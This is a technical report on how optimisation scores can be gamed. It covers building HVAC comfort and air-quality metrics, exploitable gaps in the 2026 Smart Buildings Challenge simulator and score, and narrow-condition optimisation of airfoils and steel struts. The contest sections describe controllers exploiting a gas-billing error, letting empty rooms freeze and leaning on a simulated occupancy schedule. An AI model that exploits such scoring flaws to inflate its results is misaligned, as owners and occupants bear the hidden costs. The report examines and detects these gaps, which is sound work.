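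When a score counts only the hours outside the comfort band, letting a room get colder adds nothing to the count once it is one degree too cold. An optimiser that may leave the office outside the band for 100 hours would do best to turn the heating off when heating uses the most energy, which is usually in the coldest hours. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) criticises unmet hours for penalising small and large misses equally. It also points out that degree-hours are hard to compare between buildings, because they are a running total. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for groups of buildings, instead reports the share of time outside the band, separates hours that are too cold from hours that are too hot, and describes the size of the misses.

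Engineers usually measure air quality through CO₂. IBPSA's formula adds up how far the concentration exceeds a threshold and for how long, in ppm-hours. Like degree-hours, it treats one hour at 1,000 ppm above the threshold as equal to ten hours at 100 ppm above. CO₂ tracks only the pollution that rises and falls with the number of people. If new carpets give off fumes in an empty meeting room, the CO₂ level stays low and a controller that follows it won't increase ventilation.

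Even so, scoring CO₂ can change what a controller does. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) tests a controller in both BOPTEST and the Smart Buildings Challenge. Of the two, only BOPTEST scores air quality, so for BOPTEST the researchers added a minimum airflow during occupied hours and a fresh-air damper that responds to CO₂, with a setting of 800 ppm.

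### Which rooms, which hours and which temperature

IBPSA averages both discomfort and CO₂ over the zones of a building, where a zone is a room or group of rooms that the simulator treats as one space. Suppose one zone out of ten is 5 K too cold for 100 hours and the others are fine. The average is 50 degree-hours per zone, the same as if all ten had been 0.5 K too cold for those 100 hours. An optimiser will therefore let the temperature drop in whichever zone takes the most energy to heat, perhaps a corner room on the top floor, and the same person may sit there every day. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) also averages violations over zones, although it gives comfort priority over energy whenever there is a violation.

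EnergyPlus can instead count every hour in which any zone is uncomfortable, as DesignBuilder explains. This protects the corner room, but if that room is already cold at 8:00, the optimiser can let the other nine rooms go cold then too without adding to the count.

Most measures also ignore hours when the building is supposed to be empty. This avoids wasting energy on heating an empty office, but the schedule may be wrong. In the house that Liebeskind and colleagues simulated, the family is out from about 7:00 to 20:00 on weekdays, and the acceptable range is wider during those hours. A child home sick on a weekday would not affect the score. The Californian manual counts unmet hours only when the heating or cooling is scheduled to run, and it exempts some spaces, including corridors, restrooms and changing rooms.

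The schedule can also hide late preheating. IES's *Unmet Load Hours tests*, part of the manual for a commercial simulator, explains that the test uses the night-time setting while a building changes over to its daytime temperature. If the night setting is 15 °C and the daytime setting is 21 °C, a room at 17 °C passes until the changeover ends. Staff who arrive before then are cold, but the test counts no unmet hours during that time.

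A comfort check can cover the right rooms at the right hours and still mislead if it measures only air temperature, because people also lose heat by radiation to cold surfaces around them. In still air, the temperature they feel is close to the average of the air and surface temperatures, known as the operative temperature. Beside a large, poorly insulated window, the air might be at 21 °C and the surfaces at 15 °C, so a person there would feel as if the room were at about 18 °C. A limit on air temperature alone does not stop an optimiser from producing these conditions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) used such a limit, 20 to 26 °C, because its test bed lacked the sensors needed to calculate predicted mean vote (PMV), a comfort index.

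### What recent experiments found

Liebeskind and colleagues showed that an optimiser can leave a house unheated when its score gives discomfort too little weight. Their score added the heat pump's energy use to the discomfort multiplied by a weight, and they tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. They compared two learning algorithms with model predictive control, which uses a model of the house to plan ahead, here by 24 hours. At the lowest weights, not heating at all gave the best score. Discomfort reached 2,390 kelvin-hours in two weeks, which means the house was on average 7 degrees outside the acceptable range. The predictive controller began to heat only at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11.

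Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, compared rewards with and without comfort. They trained a learning controller in CityLearn to manage five houses with air conditioning and batteries. Each version trained for 50,000 hourly steps, or about 5.7 simulated years, and they repeated the training five times with different random seeds. One reward counted only energy. The others added a comfort term, based on the distance from 21 °C, on PMV, or on the distance from the thermostat setting in a version tuned by hand. They also added a term for electricity prices or carbon, which the table calls the grid term. The results are relative to a simple rule-based controller, which scores 1:

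| Reward | Weights (energy, comfort, grid) | Electricity used | Cost | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| Simple comfort | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| PMV | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Tuned by hand | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The energy-only controller used 20% more electricity than the simple rules, so this experiment does not show a controller saving energy at the occupants' expense. Zaregarizi and Yavari blame this failure to optimise on the short training. They report no comfort results, so it is unclear whether the occupants were better off under any of the rewards.

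The results also do not show that PMV is a better comfort term. The simulated data did not include indoor temperatures, so Zaregarizi and Yavari calculated PMV from the outdoor temperature. The controller cannot affect the outdoor temperature, so this term could not reward it for making occupants comfortable. The PMV reward also had a larger grid weight than the energy-only and simple-comfort rewards, which may explain its lower peaks. The only comparison with equal weights is between PMV and the hand-tuned version, and PMV did slightly worse on every measure.

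In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Li and Zhang (2026) varied the reward weights for a learning controller in sbsim, Google's simulator of a two-storey office in Mountain View, California. The controller set the supply air and hot water temperatures for 126 zones. The standard reward gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy and carbon 0.4 each, and one variant cut the comfort weight to 0.05. The daily cost barely moved from $37.18, and no version violated the comfort limits. If the comfort weight had been limiting energy savings, cutting it should have made the building cheaper to run and less comfortable.

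The reason was the weather on the single day Li and Zhang tested, a mild July day with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C. Even with both controls at their minimum all day, the rooms stayed within their limits and the cost was $35.51. Saving energy did not require giving up comfort, so the test provides little evidence of what the same weights would do in winter. Doubling the comfort weight to 0.4 had an effect only when Li and Zhang also let the controller plan further ahead. The controller then preheated aggressively, which raised the cost to $38.49 even though there were already no violations.

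Zaregarizi and Yavari also studied who bears the discomfort. In *OccuReward* (2026), they used a database of comfort votes to work out preferred temperatures for four groups of people. A language model then wrote reward functions for a learning controller, first with only energy goals, and later with feedback on how satisfied each group was. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1:

| Group | Votes in the database | Energy goals only | With feedback on groups |
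|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 4,503 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Middle-aged women | 1,504 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| People with sensitive health | 3,798 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Elderly women | 298 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

With energy goals only, elderly women were almost never comfortable, yet the average over the four groups is 0.60, which seems mediocre but tolerable. Weighting each group by its number of votes raises the average to 0.74, because elderly women cast only 3% of the votes. An optimiser that maximised either average could gain more by making young men slightly more comfortable than by doing the same for elderly women.

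The arithmetic holds whatever the controller did, but the improvement from 0.12 to 0.80 is weak evidence that feedback on groups would help in a real building. The experiment used the same CityLearn data as *PIRS*. Zaregarizi and Yavari say this data contains no indoor temperatures, so it is unclear how they measured satisfaction. They also contradict themselves about the cause, writing in one place that elderly women needed warmer rooms and in another that the usual 25 to 26 °C was too warm for them.

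### Designing a building with and without comfort

These experiments all concern controls, but Talami and colleagues optimised the building itself, a 300-square-metre open-plan office. They varied eleven features, including its shape, the share of glass in the façade (25 to 95%), the insulation, the type of heating plant, the daytime setpoint (18 to 23 °C) and the night setting (11 to 16 °C). They simulated all 1,036,800 possible designs. Their two objectives were to minimise heating energy and the number of occupied hours in which PMV was outside ±0.5.

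Twenty-eight designs were best trade-offs, meaning that no other design was at least as good on both objectives and better on one. If two of these designs differ in energy use, the one that uses less must have more uncomfortable hours, or the other would not be a best trade-off. Talami and colleagues did not run a search without the comfort objective, but it follows that an optimiser set to minimise only heating energy would pick the design that uses the least, which is also the least comfortable of the 28. A limit on uncomfortable hours would move the choice to a design that uses more energy.

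The comfort objective does not rule out every way to game the energy score. Talami and colleagues describe the energy objective as covering heating during occupied periods. If heat supplied at night really was left out, an optimiser could warm the building before anyone arrived and so reduce the heating counted during the working day. The staff would benefit, but whoever pays for the heating would not get the saving shown in the score.

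### When better control helps both

Saving energy does not always reduce comfort. In the Brussels house, predictive control with a weight of 2 used 14% less energy over two weeks than the standard controller (2.16 kWh per square metre, compared with 2.50) and cut discomfort by 89%, from 59.1 to 6.5 kelvin-hours. The two learning algorithms did nearly as well. These controllers received perfect forecasts of the weather and of when the comfort limits would change, so they could heat before the family needed it and avoid heating when it did not. Forecasts for a real house would not be perfect.

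Schilt and colleagues simulated a house in Zurich with a comfort controller and with a controller meant to save heat. The comfort controller used slightly less heat and stayed closer to the target temperature, with a typical error of 0.30 °C compared with 0.82 °C for the other. This may be partly because the target fell from 20 to 18 °C at night, so following it closely meant letting the house cool.

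Controllers have also saved energy outside simulation. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a trial in an occupied house in which predictive control cut energy use by 18.1% and a learning controller cut it by 20.9%. Such figures need an accompanying comfort measurement, because a lower thermostat setting could produce the same savings.

Energy use and comfort can improve together only while there is waste to remove. The standard controller in Brussels wasted some heat and supplied some at the wrong time, so a better one could save energy and improve comfort. Beyond that, saving more energy meant making occupants less comfortable. When Liebeskind and colleagues lowered the weight on discomfort from 2 to 0.375, the learning controllers saved only another 5 to 8% of energy, and discomfort rose about sevenfold.

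## What did the 2026 Smart Buildings Challenge leave open to gaming?

The Smart Buildings Challenge is a contest to write software that controls heating, cooling and ventilation in simulated offices. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, lists it among its 2026 competitions. It runs until 15 January 2027, so there are no final standings yet. The organisers worked hard to stop teams from gaming the score. Two contestants, Elias Shieh and Chun Fu, measured some of the remaining gaps and published the results in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*.

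### The task and the score

Most building controllers work well only in the building their developers tuned them for. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) describe their contest to find a single controller that can run any office without further tuning. Teams practise on six simulated buildings, each with weather recorded at five places. The organisers score each controller on six other buildings with weather from five other places, which makes 30 scenarios of 30 simulated days each.

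In every building, a boiler heats a tank of water. Each air handler mixes air returning from the rooms with fresh outdoor air, cools the mixture if necessary and blows it to as many as ten zones. A damper at each zone sets how much air comes in, and a coil supplied from the tank can warm that air. Every five minutes, the controller reads the sensors and adjusts all this equipment. It can also switch an air handler off.

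For each five-minute step, the simulator calculates

loss = 0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

A controller's score is its average loss, so lower is better. Zero would mean perfect comfort with no energy use, which is impossible over a whole month. In one simulated month, Goldfeder and colleagues found that 95 of the 8,640 steps had a loss of exactly zero, all of them when the building was empty and the equipment was off.

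### How the organisers protected the score

*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier project that the simulator comes from. That project's comfort loss levelled off once a room was too cold or too hot to tolerate. Like a count of uncomfortable hours, such a loss does little to stop a very cold room from getting colder.

The contest removed this ceiling. Its comfort loss rises in proportion to how far the temperature is outside the comfort band, up to 5 K, and with the square of that distance beyond 5 K. It also weights each zone by the number of people in it, so one crowded, badly heated room can dominate a controller's score for the month.

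The simulator enforces minimum ventilation to stop controllers from saving energy by shutting off the air. Dampers stay at least 10% open, a running air handler keeps a minimum pressure in its ducts, and no more than 70% of the air it supplies can be recirculated.

In the contest, the weights on cost and carbon add up to 0.4. The 2024 experiments suggested that a combined weight of 0.6 or more could backfire. The controller might lower the water temperature, which cut gas use at once, but the zones then needed more air to stay warm, so the fans used much more electricity.

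The organisers guard against memorised answers mainly by testing controllers on hidden buildings and weather. They also run each controller without network access, limit its computing time and scan its code for references to particular buildings. *Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026) describes an earlier contest, in which the winners cut the cost of thermal energy by 36–76% compared with a baseline. According to Shieh and Fu, teams in that contest could tune their controllers by rerunning the scored scenarios, which is impossible in a real building.

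But if a gap in the score or an error in the simulator's code helps a controller in the practice buildings, it will usually help in the hidden ones too, because the score and the code are the same for every building.

### Empty rooms at −30 °C

Like most comfort measures, the contest's comfort loss ignores the temperature of empty rooms. Even the steep penalty for cold rooms is multiplied by the number of people present, so it is zero when a room is empty. The owner of a real building also needs the water pipes not to freeze, but the simulator does not model freezing and the score does not include frost damage.

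Shieh and Fu's controller builds a simple thermal model of each zone from the floor plan and corrects it with sensor readings. It uses these models to decide how late it can start heating before a working day, and lets the rooms cool until then. The coldest scenario they tested was a four-storey building with weather recorded in Fairbanks, Alaska, in January 2022. The table compares their controller, with and without a 5 °C target for empty rooms, to a baseline controller that the organisers supplied.

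| Coldest scenario | Controller | With 5 °C target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of room-time below 5 °C | 27% | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| Coldest room | −30.3 °C | 1.6 °C | 2.2 °C |
| Coldest occupied room | 9.8 °C | at least 16.3 °C | 7.1 °C |

These temperatures come from a fast approximation of the contest simulator. When Shieh and Fu reran the controller on the official simulator, with and without the target, the minimum temperatures agreed to within 0.001 degrees.

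Without the target, the controller used 149 MWh of boiler heat in the Fairbanks building, compared with 396 MWh for the baseline. Most of this saving seems to come from better control, and probably only a small part from letting empty rooms freeze. Adding the target raised boiler heat by 11% across the six cold scenarios where it was tested, whereas the controller in Fairbanks would have had to use 166% more to match the baseline.

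The target worsened the score only slightly over a wider range of weather. Shieh and Fu tested it on three sets of 18 scenarios each: a validation set, a stress set with harsher weather, and a holdout set that they scored only once. The score worsened by factors of 1.021, 1.051 and 1.007 respectively, and by a factor of 1.077 on the six cold scenarios alone. But the target nearly eliminated temperatures below 5 °C in the Fairbanks building, and it kept every occupied room in the six cold scenarios at 16.3 °C or above.

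Some of that cost comes from the ventilation rule, which is meant to protect occupants but applies even when the building is empty. It requires an air handler to take at least 30% of its air from outside. If the rooms are at 5 °C and it is −30 °C outside, a mixture with 30% outside air enters the system at −5.5 °C, and the coils have to warm it by more than ten degrees before it can heat the rooms. This makes it more expensive to protect an empty building from frost.

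A team that voluntarily adds frost protection can lose its lead to one that does not, even if the protection worsens its score only slightly. Fu also wrote a rule-based controller that follows Guideline 36, a set of standard control sequences from the American engineering society ASHRAE. The basic version keeps empty rooms at about 12 °C or above, but the version tuned for the contest lets them fall to −3 °C in severe cold. On the stress set, the model-based controller scored 4.1% better than the tuned rule-based one. It scored 0.8% worse when it alone had a frost target, but 1.4% better once the rule-based controller had a 5 °C minimum too.

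The challenge left frost protection open to gaming mainly because it didn't require it. The simulator makes the problem worse, because its heating coils still work on Monday morning after a weekend far below freezing. In a real building, the water in the coils might have frozen, in which case the controller could not have warmed the rooms before people arrived. Modelling this would add some comfort loss to the score, but not the cost of burst pipes.

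### Stale air in a second simulator

The score also leaves out air quality. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and suggested adding either a penalty or a constraint based on an ASHRAE standard. For an office, the standard requires 5 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute for each person, plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor. Twenty people in 2,000 square feet would need 220 cubic feet per minute, or about 104 litres per second.

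The contest's minimum settings do not guarantee enough fresh air, because they do not depend on how many people are present and the controller can still switch an air handler off. Shieh and Fu's controller switches an air handler off whenever none of the zones that handler serves needs heating or cooling. On a mild day, people could be working in an office with no mechanical supply of fresh air, and the score would not get worse.

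Shieh and Fu also tested their controller in BOPTEST, on one five-zone office floor in four two-week scenarios. The previous section describes how BOPTEST measures discomfort and air quality. The table lists their controller's result first, then that of BOPTEST's own controller.

| Scenario | Energy (kWh/m²) | Thermal discomfort (K·h per zone) | CO₂ above threshold (ppm·h per zone) |
|---|---|---|---|
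| Peak heating | 1.43 / 1.79 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 913 / 0 |
| Typical heating | 0.70 / 1.05 | 0.6 / 7.7 | 870 / 0 |
| Peak cooling | 2.13 / 2.19 | 7.4 / 8.6 | 0 / 80 |
| Typical cooling | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.9 / 2.7 | 12 / 20 |

In both heating scenarios, the controller saved energy and kept rooms closer to the right temperature, but CO₂ exposure rose from zero. The increase was modest, as an exposure of 913 ppm-hours over two weeks is roughly equivalent to nine hours at 100 ppm above the threshold. Versions that could not update their models from sensor data did worse, reaching as much as 4,767 ppm-hours. These increases occurred even though Shieh and Fu had added a minimum airflow and a damper that responds to CO₂.

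Reduced ventilation may explain part of the winter energy saving, but the experiment does not show how much. It covers only one floor of one building, and exposure was lower than the baseline's in both cooling scenarios. Still, it shows that the contest could favour a controller that provides worse air in winter than an ordinary controller does, without anyone noticing.

### Was the comfort penalty large enough?

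Little evidence suggests that the contest's score under-penalises discomfort. In an earlier version of Shieh and Fu's controller, comfort loss made up only 1.5% of the score on the validation set and 2.2% on the stress set. Energy and carbon accounted for the rest, so the controller rarely saved energy by letting occupied rooms go outside the comfort band.

But it kept them close to the edge. In cold weather, the controller aims for 0.28 K above the bottom of the band. An automated search for better settings reduced this margin from 0.4 K.

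The most worrying result is the occupied room at 9.8 °C in the Fairbanks building. The frost target made occupied rooms warmer but worsened the overall score, because the extra energy use counted for more than the extra warmth. The comfort penalty may therefore be too small. But a later version of the controller limited how cold rooms could get in the three hours before opening on extremely cold days, and its score on the stress set improved by 0.4%. So at least some of the discomfort may have come from poor planning, not from trading comfort for energy in a way that improved the score.

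The formula gives energy prices too little weight. Google's *Reward Functions*, the documentation for the underlying simulator, says that the energy cost is divided by the cost of running the equipment at full power at that moment. If a building used only electricity, the price would appear in both numbers and cancel out. The contest buildings also burn gas, so the price still has some effect. Shieh and Fu calculate that the weekday electricity price varies by a factor of 1.25 over the day, whereas the score's weight on a unit of electricity varies by at most 8.7%. A controller therefore gains little from moving electricity use to cheaper hours, even though this would save the owner money. The owner can lose out even if no controller exploits this flaw.

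### Heat that is missing from the gas bill

Other contestants found two errors in how the simulator accounts for heat. One concerns the difference between the hot-water setpoint (the target temperature the controller sets) and the actual water temperature in the tank.

The coils warm the rooms with water at the tank's actual temperature, but the simulator calculates the boiler's gas use from the setpoint. Suppose the tank is at 70 °C and water returns from the coils at 40 °C, so each litre has given up 30 degrees' worth of heat. If the controller has lowered the setpoint to 50 °C, the simulator counts only the gas needed to heat the water by 10 degrees. A real boiler would have burned gas to produce all 30 degrees' worth.

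To see how much the gap could improve a score, Shieh and Fu tested an earlier variant of their controller with setpoints that used it. The variant's score on the validation set improved by 22.1%, from 0.005415 to 0.004220. They never submitted this variant, but other controllers their team submitted to the public leaderboard do use the gap. The controller they analyse in the paper avoids it by keeping the setpoint at the maximum, about 77 °C, so that it is never below the tank temperature.

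This is a simulator exploit, so a stricter comfort rule would not stop it.

### Scoring on two versions of the simulator

Shieh and Fu check for this exploit by scoring each candidate twice, once on the stock simulator and once on a copy with the billing corrected. Everything else stays the same, including the building, the weather and the controller's code. If the two scores differ, the controller's result depends on the billing error. These are their results on the validation set:

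| Controller | Stock | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.034134 | 0.036033 | 5.6% worse |
| Guideline 36, basic | 0.007430 | 0.007431 | almost none |
| Guideline 36, tuned | 0.005513 | 0.005493 | 0.4% better |
| Shieh and Fu's controller | 0.004956 | 0.004956 | none |

The organisers' own baseline benefits from the error. It lowers the water temperature when the rooms need less heat, as is common in real buildings, and this is probably why it receives some heat that isn't counted. A difference between the two scores therefore shows how much a result depends on the error, but not whether anyone exploited it deliberately.

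The method needs a corrected copy, so somebody has to find the error first. It would not have revealed the frozen rooms either, because correcting the gas bill does not change the temperature of an empty building. Two matching scores can also give false reassurance, because the correction might contain a mistake or leave another error in place.

### Heat from the wrong average

The other accounting error is in the temperature of the air returning from the rooms. The simulator averages the room temperatures by floor area, but it should weight them by how much air comes from each room.

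Suppose one air handler serves two equally large rooms, one at 24 °C and the other at 16 °C, and 90% of the air passes through the colder room. The returning air should be at 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 24 = 16.8 °C, but the simulator sets it to 20 °C, adding 3.2 degrees that no heater supplied. If 90% of the air passes through the warmer room instead, the air should return at 23.2 °C, but the simulator still sets it to 20 °C, which removes 3.2 degrees. In winter, a controller can benefit from this error by sending more air to the colder rooms, which it may well do anyway because they need the heat.

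Shieh and Fu added up the heat that this error created and destroyed in 36 simulated months. Their controller's net gain was 0.19% of the boiler heat, with individual scenarios ranging from a loss of 2.1% to a gain of 2.5%. The baseline gained about 2.8% in each of the two cold scenarios they checked. They did not measure how correcting the error would change anyone's score. The results suggest that their controller doesn't depend much on the error, but a controller designed to exploit it might gain far more. Like the billing gap, this error is in the simulator, not the score.

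### Everyone goes home by seven

The simulator also has to predict when people arrive and leave. Shieh and Fu generated 166 scenarios from the official templates, and in all of them the last occupants leave by 19:00. Their controller switches off the air handlers and the hot-water pump at 18:55, because by then the loss calculation treats the building as empty.

Switching off five minutes early would hardly bother anyone in a real office. The later versions rely more heavily on the simulated schedule. One ignores the occupancy sensor for half an hour after 19:00, which improved the score by about 0.5% on the validation set and 0.6% on the stress set. This helped because the sensor reports an average over the previous five minutes, so it can show people who have just left the building. In a real office, the same reading might mean that someone is working late.

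The latest version also uses the simulator's arrival pattern to detect holidays. In each five-minute step of the arrival period, each person who has not yet arrived has a 1 in 36 chance of doing so. If a building normally holds 100 people, the chance that nobody arrives in 20 minutes on a working day is about 1 in 80,000. The controller can therefore quickly treat the day as a holiday and stop preparing the rooms. A snowstorm that delayed the whole staff would cause the same response, although the controller would start preparing the rooms again once the sensor counted someone.

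These savings depend on people behaving as the simulator predicts. If they do not, the good score comes from an inaccurate model of the occupants, so this is also a simulator error. The organisers plan to redraw the random arrivals and departures for the final check. When Shieh and Fu did this on the validation set, their score changed by only about 0.1%. But the redraw uses the same occupant model, so it does not test what happens when people stay late.

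### What the organisers have decided so far

Shieh and Fu wrote in November 2026 that the organisers aim to run the final check on a simulator with corrected billing. Until then, the organisers ask teams to keep their controllers physically consistent. They have also invited teams to describe any frost protection and what it costs, but this does not require teams to provide frost protection.

The organisers plan to rerun the top seven entries before they announce the results, but only a rerun on the corrected simulator would remove any advantage from the billing gap. The simulator is deterministic, so the stock version would reproduce that advantage exactly.

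The public leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to which controller is best. On 10 November the leading team scored 0.00470, about half the 0.00961 of the latest version in Shieh and Fu's paper. Shieh and Fu do not explain the difference, because they have not seen the other team's controller. The billing gap improved their own variant's score by 22.1%, but an improvement of that size would lower 0.00961 only to about 0.0075. The leader may have a better controller, or may gain more from the billing gap than they did.

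After the contest, Goldfeder and colleagues plan to invite the top teams to trials at four real sites. Participants will not control the equipment directly, and the trials will follow the institutions' safety rules. The pipes in those buildings can freeze, and people may stay after 19:00.

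## Does the same happen in structures, aircraft and cars?

The scores in the building cases usually left out a quantity, such as fresh air or frost protection. A score can also measure the right quantity in too few situations. A wing has to work at several speeds, a steel strut has to hold its load even if it is slightly bent, and a car has to protect people whichever front corner hits a tree. If the simulation covers only one such situation, the optimiser can improve performance there by making it worse in the others.

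In the notation of the first section, the score becomes f(x, c), where c is the conditions of use. Engineers want f to be low for every c in which the product will be used, but the optimiser minimises f(x, c₀), where c₀ is the one condition in the simulation. A wing has only one shape, so a change that lowers f at c₀ may raise it in other conditions.

### A wing designed for one speed

In 1987, Drela designed an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, by hand for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998), he used an optimiser that started from this airfoil and tried to reduce its drag.

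The score was the drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. This coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its area and the speed of the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so the coefficient rises as the aircraft slows. Drela expected the airfoil to operate at coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5, so the aircraft's top speed would be only about 22% above its lowest.

With no limits on the shape, the optimiser soon produced a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. Drela then fixed the thickness in two places, the angles of the front and back edges, and the pitching moment, which is the airflow's tendency to twist the wing. He needed to fix the pitching moment because the optimiser kept increasing it, which would have required a heavier wing.

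With these constraints and 40 free shape variables, the optimiser reduced the drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. Drela puts the reduction at 13%, though his own drag values give about 16%. When he calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, he found an improvement only in a narrow range around 1.25. This range shrank as he allowed more shape variables, until it had almost disappeared. The optimiser had made the airfoil considerably worse for practical use.

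The cause was a small bump on the surface. On a slow aircraft, air flows smoothly over the front of the wing, then separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. This leaves a pocket of slow air underneath, called a separation bubble, and the mixing where the flow reattaches adds drag. The optimiser filled the bubble with the bump, so the air could reattach with little mixing.

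But the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower coefficients, the air separates from the bump and forms a larger bubble than on a smooth wing. At higher coefficients, the flow becomes turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increases friction and soon causes a stall. Drela blames the way he formulated the problem, which the optimiser solved correctly. He adds that the formulation's shortcoming was not at all obvious at the outset.

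### Adding more flight conditions

Drela next made the score a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, and then at six. He gave more weight to the higher coefficients because they mattered more for this aircraft.

| Lift coefficients in the score | Free shape variables | Bumps | Compared with the hand-designed airfoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Better only very close to 1.25 |
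| 1.0, 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Better near both values, but worse overall |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at low coefficients, but hard to build |

Each new condition produced a new bump. The bumps became less harmful as their number grew, and Drela expected them to merge into a smooth surface if the score included enough conditions. He concluded that the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of shape variables. This takes a lot of computation, because each condition adds to the work of evaluating a design. Engineers can instead allow fewer variables or limit the curvature of the surface, but they may then miss a better design.

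More computing power can therefore make the problem worse. *An Assessment of Airfoil Design by Numerical Optimization* (Hicks, Murman and Vanderplaats, 1974) demonstrated a procedure for optimising airfoils on a computer. According to Drela, early studies like this one used few shape variables, mainly because computing was expensive. Faster methods and computers removed that limit, which had incidentally helped to prevent narrow bumps.

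Drela found the same pattern in the RAE-2822, a well-known airfoil for speeds close to that of sound. He first minimised its drag at 74% of the speed of sound (Mach 0.74) while fixing its thickness at one point. Drag fell by 40%, but the optimiser thinned the airfoil elsewhere, leaving too little depth for the spar box, the load-bearing structure inside the wing. The thickness constraint, like the score, was too narrow, because it applied at only one point.

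When Drela replaced it with a constraint on the strength of the whole spar box, drag still fell by 37%. A slight bump halfway along the airfoil eliminated the shock wave at Mach 0.74. But drag was considerably higher than before at lower speeds, and it rose rapidly above Mach 0.74. Scoring the airfoil at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 worked much better. Drela considered the result an attractive improvement over the original, apart from a hollow underside, a thin trailing edge and a stronger pitching moment.

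*NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) solved a slightly modified version of the six-condition Daedalus problem using a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slower simulator. With 18 shape variables, the search took about seven seconds on a laptop and produced an airfoil close to Drela's hand-designed one in both shape and drag. Having so few variables probably helped, because it left the optimiser little freedom to form narrow bumps.

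Even so, the new airfoil had a slight hollow in its lower surface, near the front. The wings of Daedalus were covered with thin plastic film shrunk over a frame, and the film would lift away from the frame over a hollow. Drela's own airfoil has a flatter lower surface, but his mathematical formulation, which Sharpe and Hansman kept, has no requirement about the film, and using six flight conditions could not make up for that.

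Sharpe and Hansman also point out that air turbulence and wing roughness affect where the flow over the wing becomes turbulent, so an airfoil tuned to one level of turbulence may do badly at another. Their surrogate is fast enough that the score can include several levels.

### The lightest strut

In structures, the missing condition is often a small manufacturing flaw. When a thin-walled steel tube is compressed, the whole tube can bow sideways or its walls can wrinkle. Each kind of buckling has its own critical load, and a perfect tube begins to buckle at the lower of the two.

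Suppose a square tube would bow at 100 kN and its walls would wrinkle at the same load, and an engineer changes its width but not its length or the amount of steel. The bowing load is proportional to the square of the width, while the wrinkling load is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the width, because widening the tube makes its walls both wider and thinner.

| Width | Bows at | Wrinkles at | Buckling load |
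|---|---|---|---|
| 10% narrower | 81 kN | 152 kN | 81 kN |
| Original | 100 kN | 100 kN | 100 kN |
| 10% wider | 121 kN | 68 kN | 68 kN |

The original is the best of the three. In general, the lightest perfect tube for a given load reaches both limits at once, much like the lightest truss in the first section.

Real tubes are never perfectly straight. A slightly bowed tube bends further as soon as it carries a load, which squeezes one side harder than the other. That side wrinkles early and loses stiffness, so the tube bends more and squeezes that side even harder. If the walls could withstand a much higher load than the one that buckles the whole tube, they would stay flat for longer and this feedback would be weaker. The optimiser removes that margin by making the two buckling loads equal.

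In *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (1969), van der Neut analysed this effect in a simplified strut and found that small flaws reduce its strength most when the two loads are nearly equal. The strut may then fail explosively. Structural engineers call a design with equal loads a "naive optimum", and Koiter, Thompson and Hunt were among those who studied the dangers of such designs in the 1970s.

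They and their contemporaries disagreed more about the size of the effect than about whether it existed. Koiter and Pignataro confirmed that stiffened plates were sensitive to flaws, but thought the classical formulas might overestimate the loss unless the flaws were vanishingly small. *Buckling of Locally Imperfect Stiffeners in Plates* (Fok, Rhodes and Walker, 1977) predicted a high sensitivity, particularly when the two buckling loads were close, and its predictions agreed well with tests.

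Shen and Wadee (2017), in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling*, calculated the loss for a steel tube 4.8 m long, with a cross-section of 120 by 60 mm and walls 1 mm thick. If it were perfect, the tube would bow at 22.7 kN and wrinkle at 24.6 kN. They fitted this formula to their simulations:

remaining strength = 1 − 9.15 × √(initial bow ÷ length)

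The remaining strength is a fraction of the perfect tube's buckling load.

| Initial bow | Bow ÷ length | Strength lost | Maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 mm | 1/10,000 | 9% | 20.6 kN |
| 1.2 mm | 1/4,000 | 14% | 19.4 kN |
| 2.4 mm | 1/2,000 | 20% | 18.0 kN |
| 4.8 mm | 1/1,000 | 29% | 16.1 kN |

The first half-millimetre of bow reduces the tube's strength more than the last 2.4 mm does. The loss grows with the square root of the bow, so a manufacturer would have to make the tube four times as straight to halve the loss. The formula is approximate, and Shen and Wadee elsewhere put the loss at about 25% for the largest of these bows.

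That bow is the limit recommended in Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures. When Shen and Wadee added ripples in the walls, also at the recommended limit, the loss exceeded 30%. For a tube with this cross-section whose two buckling loads are exactly equal, it reached about 40%. The Direct Strength Method, a common design rule, allows for a loss of only 22%, so for every 100 kN of ideal buckling load it would rate such a tube at 78 kN when the tube could carry about 60 kN. Shen and Wadee stress that their figures apply only to the geometry they studied.

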